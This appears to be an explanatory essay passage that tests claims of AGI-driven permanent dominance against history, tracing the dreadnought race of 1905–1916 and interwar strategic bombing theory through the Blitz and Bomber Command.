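# Past technologies expected to give their holder a permanent decisive advantage

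## What it means for a technology to give a permanent decisive advantage

Some AI researchers and company leaders believe that the first state to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, could permanently dominate all other states. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote of superhuman AI in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't". Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, suggested in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that a nation three years behind in AI could resemble an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines of the Second World War. The belief has also spread to the US government, where a commission that advises Congress on China recommended in 2024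 a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to get to AGI first, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026).

Nobody can check the claim directly, because no state has yet held a lead of that kind. But states have often pursued weapons that might give them a decisive advantage, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) observe in *Superintelligence Strategy*, and the strategists who urged them on left forecasts that can now be compared with events. People who write about AI already argue from history. Aschenbrenner cites the Gulf War of 1991 as a precedent, and Hendrycks and colleagues liken a sole owner of superhuman AI to the conquistadors among the Aztecs. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes several studies that treat the years between the discovery of nuclear fission in 1938 and the first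 atomic test in 1945 as a parallel to the present. The Gulf War and the conquistadors are flawed evidence because they were chosen for their lopsided results. A fairer test is to take the technologies that informed people thought would settle great-power competition and look at what followed.

In a guest contribution to Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading guide, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or at most stay inside one country or coalition during a war. Anyone who expects AI to give one group a decisive lead therefore has to explain what makes AI unusual.

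Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every cognitive field. An intelligence explosion is a burst of rapid AI progress driven by AI systems that improve their successors. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) traces this idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine better than any human at such work could design even better machines. When proponents write that AGI will bring dominance, they mostly mean that AGI will lead to superintelligence before rivals can react. The claim is much weaker without that step. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) concede that if advanced AI spread gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the leading state would not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage.

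### Decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the standard term, "decisive strategic advantage", which he defines as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". For states and weapons, this means a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all its rivals.

The word "all" makes this a strict standard. A state that can crush most countries but has to bargain with one does not meet it. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the advantage depends on the period, since a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also says that domination may require safety from every present and future attack, which is much more than the power to destroy. A state that could ruin each of its rivals but would be ruined in return does not dominate them. *Scenarios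 and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) goes further and redefines the advantage as having an effective countermeasure to every possible move by one's opponents, which, taken literally, includes moves they have not thought of yet.

Bostrom also distinguishes having such an advantage from using it. A holder might use it to create what he calls a "singleton", which Grace summarizes as a single decision-making agency strong enough to solve all the world's major coordination problems. A holder could also choose not to create one. This makes past cases harder to interpret, because when a state led but did not dominate, the outcome looks the same from outside whether it lacked the power or the will.

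The size of the group holding the technology also matters. Bostrom was asking whether one AI project could dictate the future, and Christiano's objection was about small groups. He estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. A great power would need a far smaller jump because it starts with a far larger share of the world's output. Its lead is easier to imagine than a company's, but its rivals have laboratories, spies and armies.

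### Three predictions that travel together

Forecasts of dominance usually combine three predictions: that a weapon will decide a war, that its first owner will keep the lead, and that the lead will bring lasting control over rivals.

These claims are about different things. Whether a weapon decides a war depends on what happens when two forces meet at a given date and only one of them has it. Whether the lead lasts depends on years of work in laboratories and factories, and on how well the leader guards its secrets. Lasting control is political, because it requires governments that have lost, or expect to lose, to obey for decades. Evidence for one claim may not support the others. Aschenbrenner cites the 100-hour ground campaign against Iraq to show what a technological lead is worth. The campaign is evidence of what such a lead can do in battle, but it is little evidence of how long the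 lead would last against a rival with its own scientists, or of who would govern afterwards.

One prediction can come true without another. A weapon might give its holder control without deciding any war, if rivals give way on seeing it. Another might win every battle in which it is used but leave the winner unable to govern the country.

The argument that AI will give its holder a permanent decisive advantage depends on several steps, all of which must hold. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, reconstruct these steps from the statements of supporters of what they call the dominance doctrine. In this doctrine, AI systems take over AI research, and the leader's margin grows until nobody can close it. The leader then uses that margin to develop new weapons and defences, and uses those, by threat or by force, to stop every other AI programme.

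*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues in a footnote that if powerful AI brought large benefits but no decisive strategic advantage, losing the race to build it would be unpleasant rather than terrible. The winner could not dominate the losers, at least if they acted together, and the losers might catch up in time. A government that accepts grave risks to be first is therefore betting on lasting control, even if all its evidence is about winning battles.

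### Four questions to ask of any lead

Four questions pull the bundle apart:

1. How large was the lead?
2. How long did it last?
3. Could its holder turn it into political control?
4. Could its holder stop others from catching up?

An invented case shows how a technology can give a very large advantage but do badly on every other criterion. Norland builds a gun that fires 80 kilometres when every other gun fires 20. In the first week of a war, it destroys the border forts of its neighbour, Sudland, without losing a soldier. Norland then shells the Sudland capital and demands that the government disband its army. The government refuses and moves inland, out of range, and Norland has too few soldiers to occupy the country. Sudland's gun foundries are also out of range, so Norland cannot destroy them. Sudland pays a clerk for the drawings and has the same gun four years later. By then, two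 distant states have started gun programmes of their own.

How long a lead lasts is a separate question from whether its holder can stop others from catching up, and the difference matters a great deal for AI. A lead can last for decades merely because nobody else can afford to follow, and then end when somebody can. But even a six-month lead can become permanent if its holder uses that time to shut down every other programme. Short leads are therefore reassuring only if their holders could not have used them to do this.

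### Imitation, countermeasures and lock-in

Sudland's purchase of the drawings is an example of imitation, in which a rival acquires the same technology by developing it, buying it or stealing it. The usual measure of imitation is the lag, the calendar time between the leader's first working version and the rival's. According to Grace's summary, leading projects in the historical examples Bostrom considered were a few months to a few years ahead.

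Sudland could instead have dug its forts into hillsides and scattered its troops in small groups, leaving few targets worth hitting with the great gun. This would have been a countermeasure, a different weapon, tactic or posture that reduces the value of the leader's technology. Norland would still own the only long-range gun in the world but would have much less use for it. Counting who owns a technology can therefore be misleading, because a state can lose its advantage while keeping its monopoly. Countermeasures can also come sooner and cost less than imitation, because a state without the industry to build a gun may still be able to dig in its forts and disperse its troops.

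Both responses figure in the argument about AI. Rendall and colleagues report the political scientist James Fearon's view that a country could protect its nuclear forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. They also cite writers who think espionage would make any AI lead short-lived. Aschenbrenner, who believes such a lead could bring complete dominance, also thinks its owner could lose it through carelessness. He expects China to be able to steal the key algorithms, or the trained systems themselves, unless American laboratories become much harder to penetrate.

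A leader that wants a permanent advantage has to defeat both responses. Lock-in means using a temporary lead to prevent rivals from ever catching up. The forcible version is the final step of the dominance doctrine, in which the leader attacks rival programmes or threatens to. Amadori and colleagues also find a diplomatic version among proponents, in which a coalition of democracies gets far enough ahead to press other states into an agreement that limits who may have the technology. A third method is to control a scarce input that rivals need, such as advanced computer chips.

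Writing on AI policy often uses "lock in" in a weaker sense, to mean keeping a lead rather than winning permanently. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, proposes that the United States and its allies "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months, mainly by tightening controls on chip exports and preventing Chinese companies from copying the abilities of American models. This would keep China about that far behind for as long as the controls worked, but it would not end the contest. Anthropic does not claim that it would, and *2028* warns that talk of a "race" wrongly suggests a finish line beyond which one side has conclusively won.

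### First strike and second strike

Any state that hopes to impose its will on all its rivals today has to deal with the nuclear weapons that some of them have. In nuclear strategy, a disarming first strike is an attack that destroys an opponent's nuclear forces before the opponent can use them. A secure second strike is a nuclear force that can retaliate even after a surprise attack.

Suppose a country keeps 200 nuclear bombs at three airfields. An enemy that attacks those airfields without warning may destroy the whole arsenal and leave the country at its mercy. Now suppose the country puts its weapons on submarines that the enemy cannot find and on trucks that keep moving. Even if an attack destroys 95 per cent of them, ten remain, which is enough to wreck ten cities. Such an attack would be a great success in any other kind of war, but no sensible government would want the result. Nuclear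 weapons therefore make dominance hard to achieve, because the attacker has to destroy nearly all of them or have a missile defence good enough to stop the rest.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reduces the attacker's choice to a formula. Let π be the probability that a first strike succeeds, V the value of success, D the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I a cost that the attacker pays either way. The strike breaks even when πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, so the prize has to be worth at least

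V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

If D is 100 and I is 1, figures chosen only for illustration, the prize must be worth about 12 when the chance of success is 90 per cent, and 910 when it is 10 per cent. The second figure is roughly nine times the damage of a nuclear war. As the chance of success falls towards zero, the required prize grows without limit. When two opponents both have a secure second strike, this calculation applies to each of them, and strategists call the resulting standoff mutual assured destruction.

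Katzke and Futerman conclude that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "strategic monopoly" only for a lead that undermines this ability.

The formula assumes that waiting is safe, which is true only while each side trusts its own forces to survive. A government that comes to suspect a rival can find its submarines has a reason to fire before it loses the ability to. Rendall and colleagues point out that fear of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis even if no such strike would have worked.

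## The dreadnought battleship, 1905 to 1914

On 2 December 1906 the Royal Navy commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so much more advanced than existing ones that later ships of its type were called dreadnoughts. Britain, which already had the world's largest fleet and the most battleships, was the only country with a dreadnought in service for almost three years. Germany had its own from October 1909, but Britain still had far more when war began in 1914.

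### What was new about the ship

A typical battleship of 1900 carried four 12-inch guns in two turrets and various smaller guns along its sides. Its piston engines drove it at 15 to 18 knots and were liable to break down if the crew ran them at full speed for long. *Dreadnought* had ten 12-inch guns in five turrets and could fire eight of them to the same side, as John Abbatiello explains in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, while an older ship could fire four.

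Using a single size of gun also made aiming easier. Gunners found the range by watching where their shells splashed and correcting the next shot. By the early 1900s navies expected to fight at about 6,000 yards, far enough that crews had to wait for their shells to land before correcting their aim. If a ship fired guns of several sizes at once, observers could not tell which guns had made which splashes. Torpedoes were also gaining range, which made it dangerous to get close enough for smaller guns to be effective.

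*Dreadnought* was also the first battleship driven by steam turbines, in which steam spins a shaft directly instead of pushing pistons up and down. Turbines had already driven small warships and some passenger ships. They let *Dreadnought* hold almost 21 knots continuously. A fleet that is a few knots faster than its enemy can catch a retreating force or escape a stronger one.

*Jane's Fighting Ships*, the standard annual reference book, rated HMS *Dreadnought* the equal of two or three ordinary battleships. The comparison applied to British battleships as well as foreign ones. Britain was still building two ships of the older kind, the *Lord Nelson* class, at about £1.5 million each.

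Portsmouth dockyard laid HMS Dreadnought's keel on 2 October 1905 and had her ready 14 months later, partly by using guns and turrets made for other ships. A large warship normally took two years. William White, a former head of naval design, complained that nobody could repeat the feat and that the official cost of £1,680,000 was far below the real one. In the 2010 article *HMS Dreadnought (1906)*, Ross argues that the hurry later did Britain real harm because it committed the navy to a type of ship that its creator meant to replace.

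### What Fisher expected of her

*Dreadnought*'s creator was Admiral Sir John Fisher, who became First Sea Lord, the navy's professional head, in October 1904. By 1901 he was already writing to a journalist about ships on new principles that would "stagger humanity". According to Ross, Britain built *Dreadnought* so fast partly to deter rivals, who might hesitate over their own programmes after seeing what British yards could do.

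Fisher often relied on deterrence, the subject of Dunley's *Sir John Fisher and the policy of strategic deterrence, 1904-1908* (2015). Within months of taking office, he was playing on Germany's worries about its exposed Baltic coast. By November 1907 he was confident enough to tell the country, in a speech at a London banquet, to "Sleep quiet in your beds". The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1909) quoted the line against him sixteen months later, when much of the country was panicking about German battleships.

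Overawing Germany was a much smaller ambition than a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense. Fisher wanted Britain to stay first at sea, and battleships could not have occupied Berlin, however many Britain built. He also had to do it cheaply, because the economy was slowing, naval costs were rising, and the Liberal government that took office in December 1905 wanted money for old-age pensions. Lord Selborne, the minister in charge of the navy when Fisher arrived, had told the admirals to stop asking for the ideal fleet and think instead: "Here is a sovereign; How much can we squeeze out of it". Using one size of heavy gun saved money because the navy needed only one stock of heavy shells and fewer kinds of spare part.

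Fisher himself doubted whether battleships had a future. In January 1904 he told the prime minister, Arthur Balfour, that because of submarines "no Fleet will be able to remain in the Mediterranean or the English Channel" within a few years. He wanted submarines and torpedo boats to guard the British coast, and fast, lightly armoured ships with heavy guns, later called battlecruisers, to protect trade and the empire. The construction budget for 1905–6 fits this plan rather well, since it provided for only one battleship and four large cruisers, one of which the navy later dropped.

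Historians have disagreed for decades about why Britain built *Dreadnought*. Arthur Marder, whose five-volume history long dominated the subject, thought the Admiralty already saw Germany as the enemy and that the ship was central to meeting the threat. Jon Sumida thought the budget crisis mattered most. Charles Fairbanks argued that Fisher mainly wanted to simplify guns and ammunition, and that *Dreadnought* was a by-product of a failed battlecruiser revolution. Nicholas Lambert added Fisher's plans for submarines to the explanation.

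Ross builds on the later writers and calls *Dreadnought* a "technology demonstrator". He gives three reasons why Fisher would rush to build a battleship while hoping to abolish the type. First, doubters would take turbines and main guns of a single calibre more seriously once they had seen them in a battleship. Second, the public and politicians were not ready to give up battleships, so any they insisted on might as well be good. Third, the navy's chief designer had designed *Dreadnought*, so Fisher could have her built at Portsmouth under his supervision, whereas a private firm had designed the first battlecruiser, *Invincible*.

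If that was the plan, it went wrong almost at once. Fisher set up a committee to study merging the battleship and the cruiser, and packed it with his supporters. By the time it met, Japan had destroyed the Russian fleet and relations with France were improving. The only likely enemy left was Germany, which was building battleships. In January 1906 the committee recommended that all the large armoured ships in the next budget be dreadnoughts. The first battlecruiser was not ready for trials until the autumn of 1908, two years after *Dreadnought*, and by then the public saw the dreadnought as the more important ship.

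Ross explains the 1905–6 order better than Marder does. Ross's account of Fisher's motives is shakier, since much of it rests on what Fisher "may have" thought, and Fisher contradicted himself. In one 1904 paper, Fisher declared the old battleship useless but also listed a 21-knot battleship among the four types the navy needed. Christopher Bell criticizes Lambert's version, and Capet summarizes their long exchange in the journal *War in History*. But if Ross and Lambert are even roughly right, Fisher, who was most responsible for the Dreadnought, never expected ships of its type to dominate the sea for long.

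### Whether Britain threw away its lead

Since 1889 Britain had aimed to have at least as many battleships as the next two naval powers combined. Critics at the time and since have accused Fisher of throwing away Britain's lead by making its older battleships obsolete. Once only dreadnoughts counted, Britain had one and Germany had none, a gap that a newcomer could hope to close.

Ministers resisted counting dreadnoughts alone. In July 1908 a correspondent in The Spectator (1908) praised two of them for reminding people of the powerful older fleet, and called that way of counting "fatal". He had a point, because neither navy had many new ships yet and the old ones could still fight, but his argument weakened as the navies launched more dreadnoughts.

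John Brooks makes the fullest case against Fisher in "*Dreadnought*: Blunder, or Stroke of Genius?" (2007). The British navy's traditional policy was to let others innovate and then overtake them with its faster shipyards. Fisher dropped that policy early in 1905, when Britain's position was strong and getting stronger. The United States was the only other country working towards an all-big-gun battleship, and it was moving slowly. Germany would not consider more than four 11-inch guns until it heard about *Dreadnought*. Brooks allows that Fisher's policy had some successes but finds it risky, poorly thought out, reliant on bad intelligence and unnecessary.

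Fisher's defenders reply that the idea of an all-big-gun battleship was already circulating. In 1903 the Italian engineer Vittorio Cuniberti published a design for a British battleship with twelve 12-inch guns, and an American naval officer, Homer Poundstone, proposed a similar ship that year. Naval Gazing, a naval history site, traces American thinking on the subject to 1901. Japan laid down the *Satsuma* five months before *Dreadnought* and planned to give her twelve 12-inch guns, but a shortage left her with four.

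All this shows that somebody would have built a dreadnought before long, but not that Britain had to be first. The United States laid down its first two in December 1906 and finished them in early 1910. Britain could have started one on the same day and, at the ordinary two-year pace, finished it about a year earlier.

Ross has a better reply, based mainly on domestic concerns. Shipyards needed steady orders to keep their workers and machinery, and Parliament was in uproar in 1906 when the Admiralty dropped a single battleship. Fisher therefore had to order something, and more *Lord Nelsons* would have been poor value with the faster *Invincibles* already on order. This is a fair defence of the decision, but in making it Ross concedes most of what Brooks says about the foreign threat.

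### Germany copies the ship

*Dreadnought* did not make the Germans hesitate, if that was its purpose. The German naval attaché in London reported early in 1905 that Britain was planning a new kind of battleship. By that autumn, before the ship was launched, Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, the minister who ran Germany's naval expansion, had decided to match it. He did not consult the chancellor, the foreign ministry or the treasury. In May 1906 the German parliament passed his bill, which raised spending by 35 per cent over the previous programme to pay for two dreadnoughts and a large cruiser each year.

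Tirpitz planned a fleet about two-thirds the size of Britain's. He believed attacking it would be so risky that Britain would have to treat Germany as an equal. The dreadnought was expensive, but it suited him because it devalued the old British fleet. He thought the British had made a mistake by introducing it and would realise this if Germany did not back down.

The first German dreadnought, SMS *Nassau*, entered service on 1 October 1909, two years and ten months after HMS *Dreadnought*. It was a partial copy, with twelve 11-inch guns but the old piston engines, and German battleships had no turbines until 1912. The new ships were also too big for the Kiel Canal, the shortcut between Germany's Baltic and North Sea bases. Germany spent from 1907 to the summer of 1914 widening the canal, an expense that Britain, with its open coasts, did not have.

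Secrecy did very little to slow foreign navies. Fisher had been unusually secretive about the design, but White objected at the time that nobody can hide a battleship from professionals, so foreign navies had the information they needed and only the British public did not know.

Britain could in principle have made its lead permanent by attacking the German fleet in peacetime. It had done something similar in 1807, when it attacked Copenhagen and carried off the Danish fleet to keep it from Napoleon. German leaders feared a repeat, and Fisher later wrote that he had suggested one to King Edward VII. The government never took up the idea, which would have meant starting a European war to sink ships that Britain could simply outnumber.

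### The scare of 1909

Outnumbering Germany's dreadnoughts took more effort than the British government had hoped. In December 1907 the Admiralty proposed to cut the next year's programme to one dreadnought and one large cruiser. Three months later Tirpitz got another naval law passed, which raised German construction from three large ships a year to four. In the autumn of 1908 the British attaché in Berlin reported that Germany had started a battleship ahead of schedule. The shipbuilder had asked for the contract early to avoid laying off workers in Danzig, but officials in London took it for a secret acceleration of the German programme.

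On 16 March 1909 Reginald McKenna, the minister for the navy, told the House of Commons that Germany would have 13 dreadnoughts by 1911 instead of the expected nine, against 16 for Britain. The United Press Association's *Grave Situation*, a cable sent the next day, described members who had meant to vote against the naval budget wavering as he spoke. The Spectator reported that week that Balfour, by then leader of the opposition, had calculated that Germany could have 13 to Britain's ten by December 1910. He asked whether Britain would be keeping up with even one other power. In another note the magazine declined to go into the government's own forecasts, calling them ["so confused and so tentative"](#).

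McKenna added that Germany might complete four more by April 1912, according to *The British Navy*, a newspaper report of the time on Papers Past. German yards built more slowly than he feared. Germany had five dreadnoughts and battlecruisers in service at the end of 1910 and nine at the end of 1911, the number McKenna had said was out of date. He had admitted in the debate that Britain no longer knew how fast the Germans were building, and the government responded to what they might be able to build.

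The British cabinet had been split between building four new dreadnoughts and six, and it settled on four at once and four more if they proved necessary. A Conservative politician supplied the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait", and Britain built all eight. McKenna's naval budget for the next year came to £40.6 million, a total he called gigantic when he presented it (Hansard, 1910).

Germany could not sustain the naval race with Britain. Its national debt had doubled between 1900 and 1908, parliament resisted new taxes, and it was also paying for the largest army in Europe. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, would count these constraints as a limit on Germany's adoption capacity, meaning the money and organisational flexibility needed to adopt a military innovation. As Russia rearmed, the German government gave priority to army funding. By 1912 it had in effect given up trying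 to match British construction, although it continued to build some battleships.

When war broke out in August 1914, Britain had 29 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers and Germany had 17, by Abbatiello's count. This ratio of 1.7 to 1 was well above the 1.2 to 1 that McKenna had feared. The design had stopped being a British advantage in 1909, but Britain still had more ships, and it had to keep buying new ones every year to maintain that lead.

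Britain's naval lead gave it little influence over German policy. In 1912 Germany offered to accept British naval superiority if Britain promised to stay neutral in any war that Germany had not started. Britain refused because its superiority was already secure and it would have gained nothing from the promise. Two years later the countries were at war, as Phillip Karber stresses in his foreword to Skold's *The Race with No Finish Line* (2023).

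### Mines, torpedoes and submarines

Fisher's warnings about submarines came true quickly. On 22 September 1914 a single German submarine sank three old British cruisers in little more than an hour, killing nearly 1,500 men. In October one mine sank HMS *Audacious*, a dreadnought barely a year old. Mines and submarines cost a tiny fraction of what a battleship did, but they now limited where battleships could go. Three days after the *Audacious* sank, Sir John Jellicoe, who commanded the main British fleet, warned the Admiralty that he would not follow the Germans if they turned away from him in battle, because he would expect them to be leading him over mines and submarines.

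The British fleet spent most of the war anchored in the far north of Scotland, from where it could close the exits of the North Sea without going near the German coast. *Dreadnought* never fired at an enemy battleship. Its only success was ramming and sinking a submarine in March 1915.

The two fleets fought only one major battle, off Jutland on 31 May 1916, with 37 British dreadnoughts and battlecruisers against 21 German. Jellicoe twice got his line across the head of the German line, the position admirals wanted. When German destroyers fired torpedoes to cover their fleet's escape, he turned away, and the Germans got home during the night. Britain lost 14 ships and about 6,000 men, and Germany lost 11 ships and about 2,500 men. Three of the British losses were battlecruisers, including *Invincible*, but neither side lost a dreadnought battleship.

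British naval superiority still sustained the blockade of Germany, which continued after Jutland and did serious damage over four years. But the blockade worked slowly, and Germany responded with submarines rather than battleships. Five weeks after Jutland, Admiral Reinhard Scheer, who had commanded the German fleet in the battle, told the Kaiser that even a victory at sea would not force Britain to make peace. He recommended using submarines against merchant ships instead.

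Britain was badly exposed to attacks on merchant shipping because it imported more than half of its food. Germany began sinking merchant ships without warning or restriction in February 1917, and in April its submarines and mines destroyed more than 800,000 tons of shipping. Jellicoe, by then First Sea Lord, did not think Britain could survive losses at that rate. The campaign also helped to bring the United States into the war against Germany. Losses fell after the navy began escorting merchant ships in convoys that spring. This required destroyers, which the battle fleet had been keeping for its own protection.

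## Strategic bombing from Douhet to 1945

The First World War lasted four years because neither side could break through the trenches and the naval blockades worked slowly. Air officers in several countries came to believe that bombers offered a quicker way to win. Strategic bombing means attacking a country's cities, factories and transport instead of its forces in the field. Between the wars, its advocates predicted that it would settle the next war in days or weeks, before armies could do much.

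### Victory for whoever struck first

The Italian general Douhet (1921) made the best-known version of the prediction in *The Command of the Air*. He began by arguing that nothing could stop bombers. An enemy could send his whole force against any one of twenty cities. A defender who did not know which city came next would have to guard each with a force as large as the enemy's, so he would need twenty times as many aircraft. Douhet compared anti-aircraft gunners to a man on a bicycle chasing a pigeon.

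He also thought civilians would give way quickly. Soldiers in a trench might fight on after losing two-thirds of their number, but workers would desert a factory after seeing one machine shop destroyed. He calculated that ten aircraft carrying two tons of bombs each could destroy everything in a circle 500 metres across, using a mixture of explosives, incendiaries and poison gas. A force of 1,000 bombers, with half of them flying each day, could destroy fifty such areas daily. He expected the people to rise up and demand peace before their army and navy had mobilised.

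Douhet therefore wanted to spend almost nothing on air defence. He argued that a country should endure whatever damage the enemy did and do more damage faster. He thought the side that lost in the air would have to accept any terms the winner set, which is close to what Bostrom means by a decisive strategic advantage.

Other officers held similar views. Sir Hugh Trenchard, who ran the Royal Air Force through the 1920s, claimed without real evidence that the effect of bombing on morale outweighed the physical damage by twenty to one. In July 1921 the American general Billy Mitchell had his aircraft sink the *Ostfriesland*, a German dreadnought that had survived Jutland. The ship was anchored and undefended, but Mitchell took the result as proof that aircraft had made battleships obsolete. He later argued that bombers could win wars by attacking a country's "vital centres".

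Instructors at the US Air Corps Tactical School in Alabama preferred to bomb industry. According to their "industrial web" theory, the parts of a modern economy depended on one another so closely that losing a few essential products would halt the rest. They often cited a flood in Pittsburgh that had shut a plant making a small spring for propellers and held up aircraft production across the country. In August 1941 four former instructors wrote the American plan for an air war against Germany. They listed 154 targets and suggested that six months of full-scale attacks on them might make an invasion unnecessary.

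How much of this came from Douhet is uncertain. The catalogue note for UBC Press's 2009 reissue of *The Command of the Air* calls his theories crucial at the American school. Parton, in *Historic Book Review*, is more doubtful about Douhet's reputation and remarks that many more people have heard of the book than have read it. The London edition Parton reviews came out in 1943, when British bombers had already been attacking German cities for three years.

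The advantage Douhet described belonged to whichever country attacked first, and it would last only because the victim would surrender before it could recover. He did not claim that any country would have a monopoly on bombers. Several countries already had them when he wrote, and he expected the first one with an independent air force to lead only until others followed its example.

A theory of this kind frightens people more than it tempts them, since anyone might be a victim. Stanley Baldwin, then leader of the British Conservatives but not prime minister, told the House of Commons on 10 November 1932 that "the bomber will always get through". The historian Brett Holman prints the whole speech on his blog Airminded. Baldwin argued that fighters defending a large town might have to search a hundred cubic miles of cloud for aircraft flying at 20,000 feet. He concluded that the only defence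 was to kill the enemy's women and children faster than the enemy killed one's own, and he hoped that countries would abolish their air forces. By 1934 nobody in Parliament's debate on the subject disputed his claim, according to Airminded's *It's that quote again — II* (2019). Baldwin used it to argue that Britain should have as many aircraft as its rivals, while the Labour opposition used it to argue that building more was futile.

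Germany profited from this fear before the war began. Winston Churchill later wrote that ministers had to imagine "the most frightful scenes of ruin and slaughter in London" if they quarrelled with Hitler. Historians disagree about how much this fear influenced Britain's decision in September 1938 to let Germany take the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia, but it certainly had some influence. Germany had little ability to carry out such an attack at the time. That same month Hellmuth Felmy, a German air force general, reported that his bombers could do little more than harass Britain from bases in Germany.

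### British forecasts and the Blitz

In 1924 the British Air Staff assumed that each ton of bombs dropped on a crowded city would kill or injure fifty people. It based this on German raids on London in 1917 and 1918, especially sixteen night raids that caused about 52 casualties per ton. Titmuss (1950) notes in *The Expected Attack*, a chapter of the official history of Britain's wartime social services, that the whole country suffered only 16 casualties per ton in the First World War.

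By 1937 most senior civil servants no longer knew where the figure of fifty casualties per ton came from, according to the next chapter, *The Expected Consequences*, but they kept multiplying by it as the Air Staff raised its estimate of the bombs to come. The forecast for London on the first day of a war rose from 100 tons in 1924 to as much as 3,500 by 1937. In 1938, after reports of Italian raids on Barcelona, officials planning air-raid precautions also raised the casualty rate, to 72 per ton.

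The government prepared for mass death and mass panic. The Ministry of Health sent local authorities a million burial forms in April 1939. London's police commissioner asked for about 17,000 soldiers to control crowds trying to leave the city. A group of eminent psychiatrists warned that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one.

The Blitz, the main German bombing campaign against Britain, ran from September 1940 to May 1941. The outcomes below come from *Arithmetic of Stress*, a later chapter of Titmuss's history.

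| | Forecast before the war | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs on London | Nearly 10,000 tons in the first fortnight | Less than 10,000 tons from piloted aircraft in the whole war |
| Casualties per ton | 50 to 72 | 15 to 20 in large cities, 1940–41 |
| Civilian deaths | 600,000 in sixty days | About 60,000 in the whole war |
| Houses destroyed | At least 500,000 in the first year | 222,000 in the whole war |

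Part of the gap arose because Germany did not attack London when war broke out and had no bases close to Britain until it conquered France and the Low Countries in 1940. Neither side used gas against the other's cities, partly because each feared retaliation. But the forecasts also overestimated the harm a ton of bombs would do. Titmuss thought the difference was far too large for technical reasons alone to explain. He attributed some of it to shelters and evacuation, which left fewer people exposed, and some to experts who had uncritically accepted the evidence of 1917 and 1918.

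His averages allow a rough test of Douhet's arithmetic. Douhet thought 20 tons of bombs would wipe out a circle 500 metres across. If those bombs were all high explosive, they would have destroyed about 200 British houses and killed between 80 and 100 people, which is terrible for a neighbourhood but not enough to bring down a government.

Officials had underestimated how many people the bombing would make homeless. The bombs drove 35 people from their homes for every civilian they killed, and about 2.25 million had become homeless by June 1941. They moved in with relatives, slept in shelters and mostly went back to work. The bombing was far heavier than anything in the First World War, but it produced no uprising and no serious popular demand for peace. Titmuss cautions that people might have coped less well if the attack had come as early and as heavily as the government feared.

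### Finding the bombers and finding the targets

Baldwin's geometric argument was sound in 1932, when fighter pilots had to find bombers by eye. In February 1935 the physicist Robert Watson-Watt showed that a receiver on the ground could detect an aircraft from the radio waves it reflected. By the outbreak of war Britain had a chain of radar stations along its south and east coasts. Control rooms combined the radar readings with telephone reports from observers and directed fighters to the bombers by radio.

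Radar also undermined Douhet's calculation. He reasoned that a defender would need twenty forces to protect twenty cities, because the defender could not know which one the enemy would attack. With radar, fighters could wait on the ground until the bombers were coming, then fly where they were needed, so one force could protect many cities. In the autumn of 1940 the German air force gave up large daylight raids on Britain because its losses were too high.

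The Luftwaffe then attacked by night, when bombers were again hard to intercept. In *Air Operations by Fighter Command*, a report on his time in charge of Britain's fighters, Douglas (1948) wrote that the night bomber was the most urgent problem facing the defences in November 1940. Some fighters carried their own radar, but its range was limited to the aircraft's height, and to about three and a half miles at most. Somebody therefore had to guide the pilot to within three miles of a bomber, at roughly the same height, before the radar was any use. Only six of Douglas's squadrons had the equipment, and their aircraft were all too slow and too lightly armed.

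Darkness protected bombers from fighters but made targets harder to find. The British, like the Germans, had switched to night bombing after heavy losses by day. Some of their early daylight raids lost as many as half the aircraft, according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*. Reports from crews returning from the night raids encouraged them.

In August 1941 David Bensusan-Butt, a civil servant, checked those reports at the request of one of Churchill's advisers. Some bombers photographed the ground as they released their bombs. Butt compared more than 600 of these photographs, taken in June and July, with the targets the crews believed they had attacked. Only one aircraft in three had come within five miles of its target. Over French ports the share was two in three, but over the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, it was one in ten, and on moonless nights one in fifteen. These figures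 overstate the crews' accuracy, because Butt counted only aircraft whose crews claimed to have attacked, which left out many others. A circle with a five-mile radius also covers nearly 80 square miles, so a bomber could miss the city and still count as a success.

Douhet had written that accuracy did not matter because the targets would be large. After failing to hit factories, Britain adopted his view by default and targeted whole cities. From February 1942 the campaign's main purpose was to break the morale of German industrial workers. Mark Stout of War on the Rocks points out that nobody quite knew what breaking morale meant or how it would win the war, and that the Blitz seemed to have stiffened British morale.

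Navigation improved slowly. Gee, a radio system that British bombers began to use widely in 1942, could locate an aircraft only to within a diamond-shaped area three to four miles long and up to half a mile wide, according to the official history published by the Government of Canada. In April 1942, one Canadian pilot reported only that his bombs had fallen "over Germany".

Britain came closest to Douhet's vision at Hamburg in July 1943. Its bombers blinded German radar with strips of metal foil and started fires that killed nearly 40,000 people. About a million fled. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, told Hitler that six more attacks like it could halt arms production. But Germany adapted its night fighters within months, and the British lost 95 of 795 bombers in a raid on Nuremberg the following March. Hamburg regained about four-fifths of its output within five months of the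 bombing.

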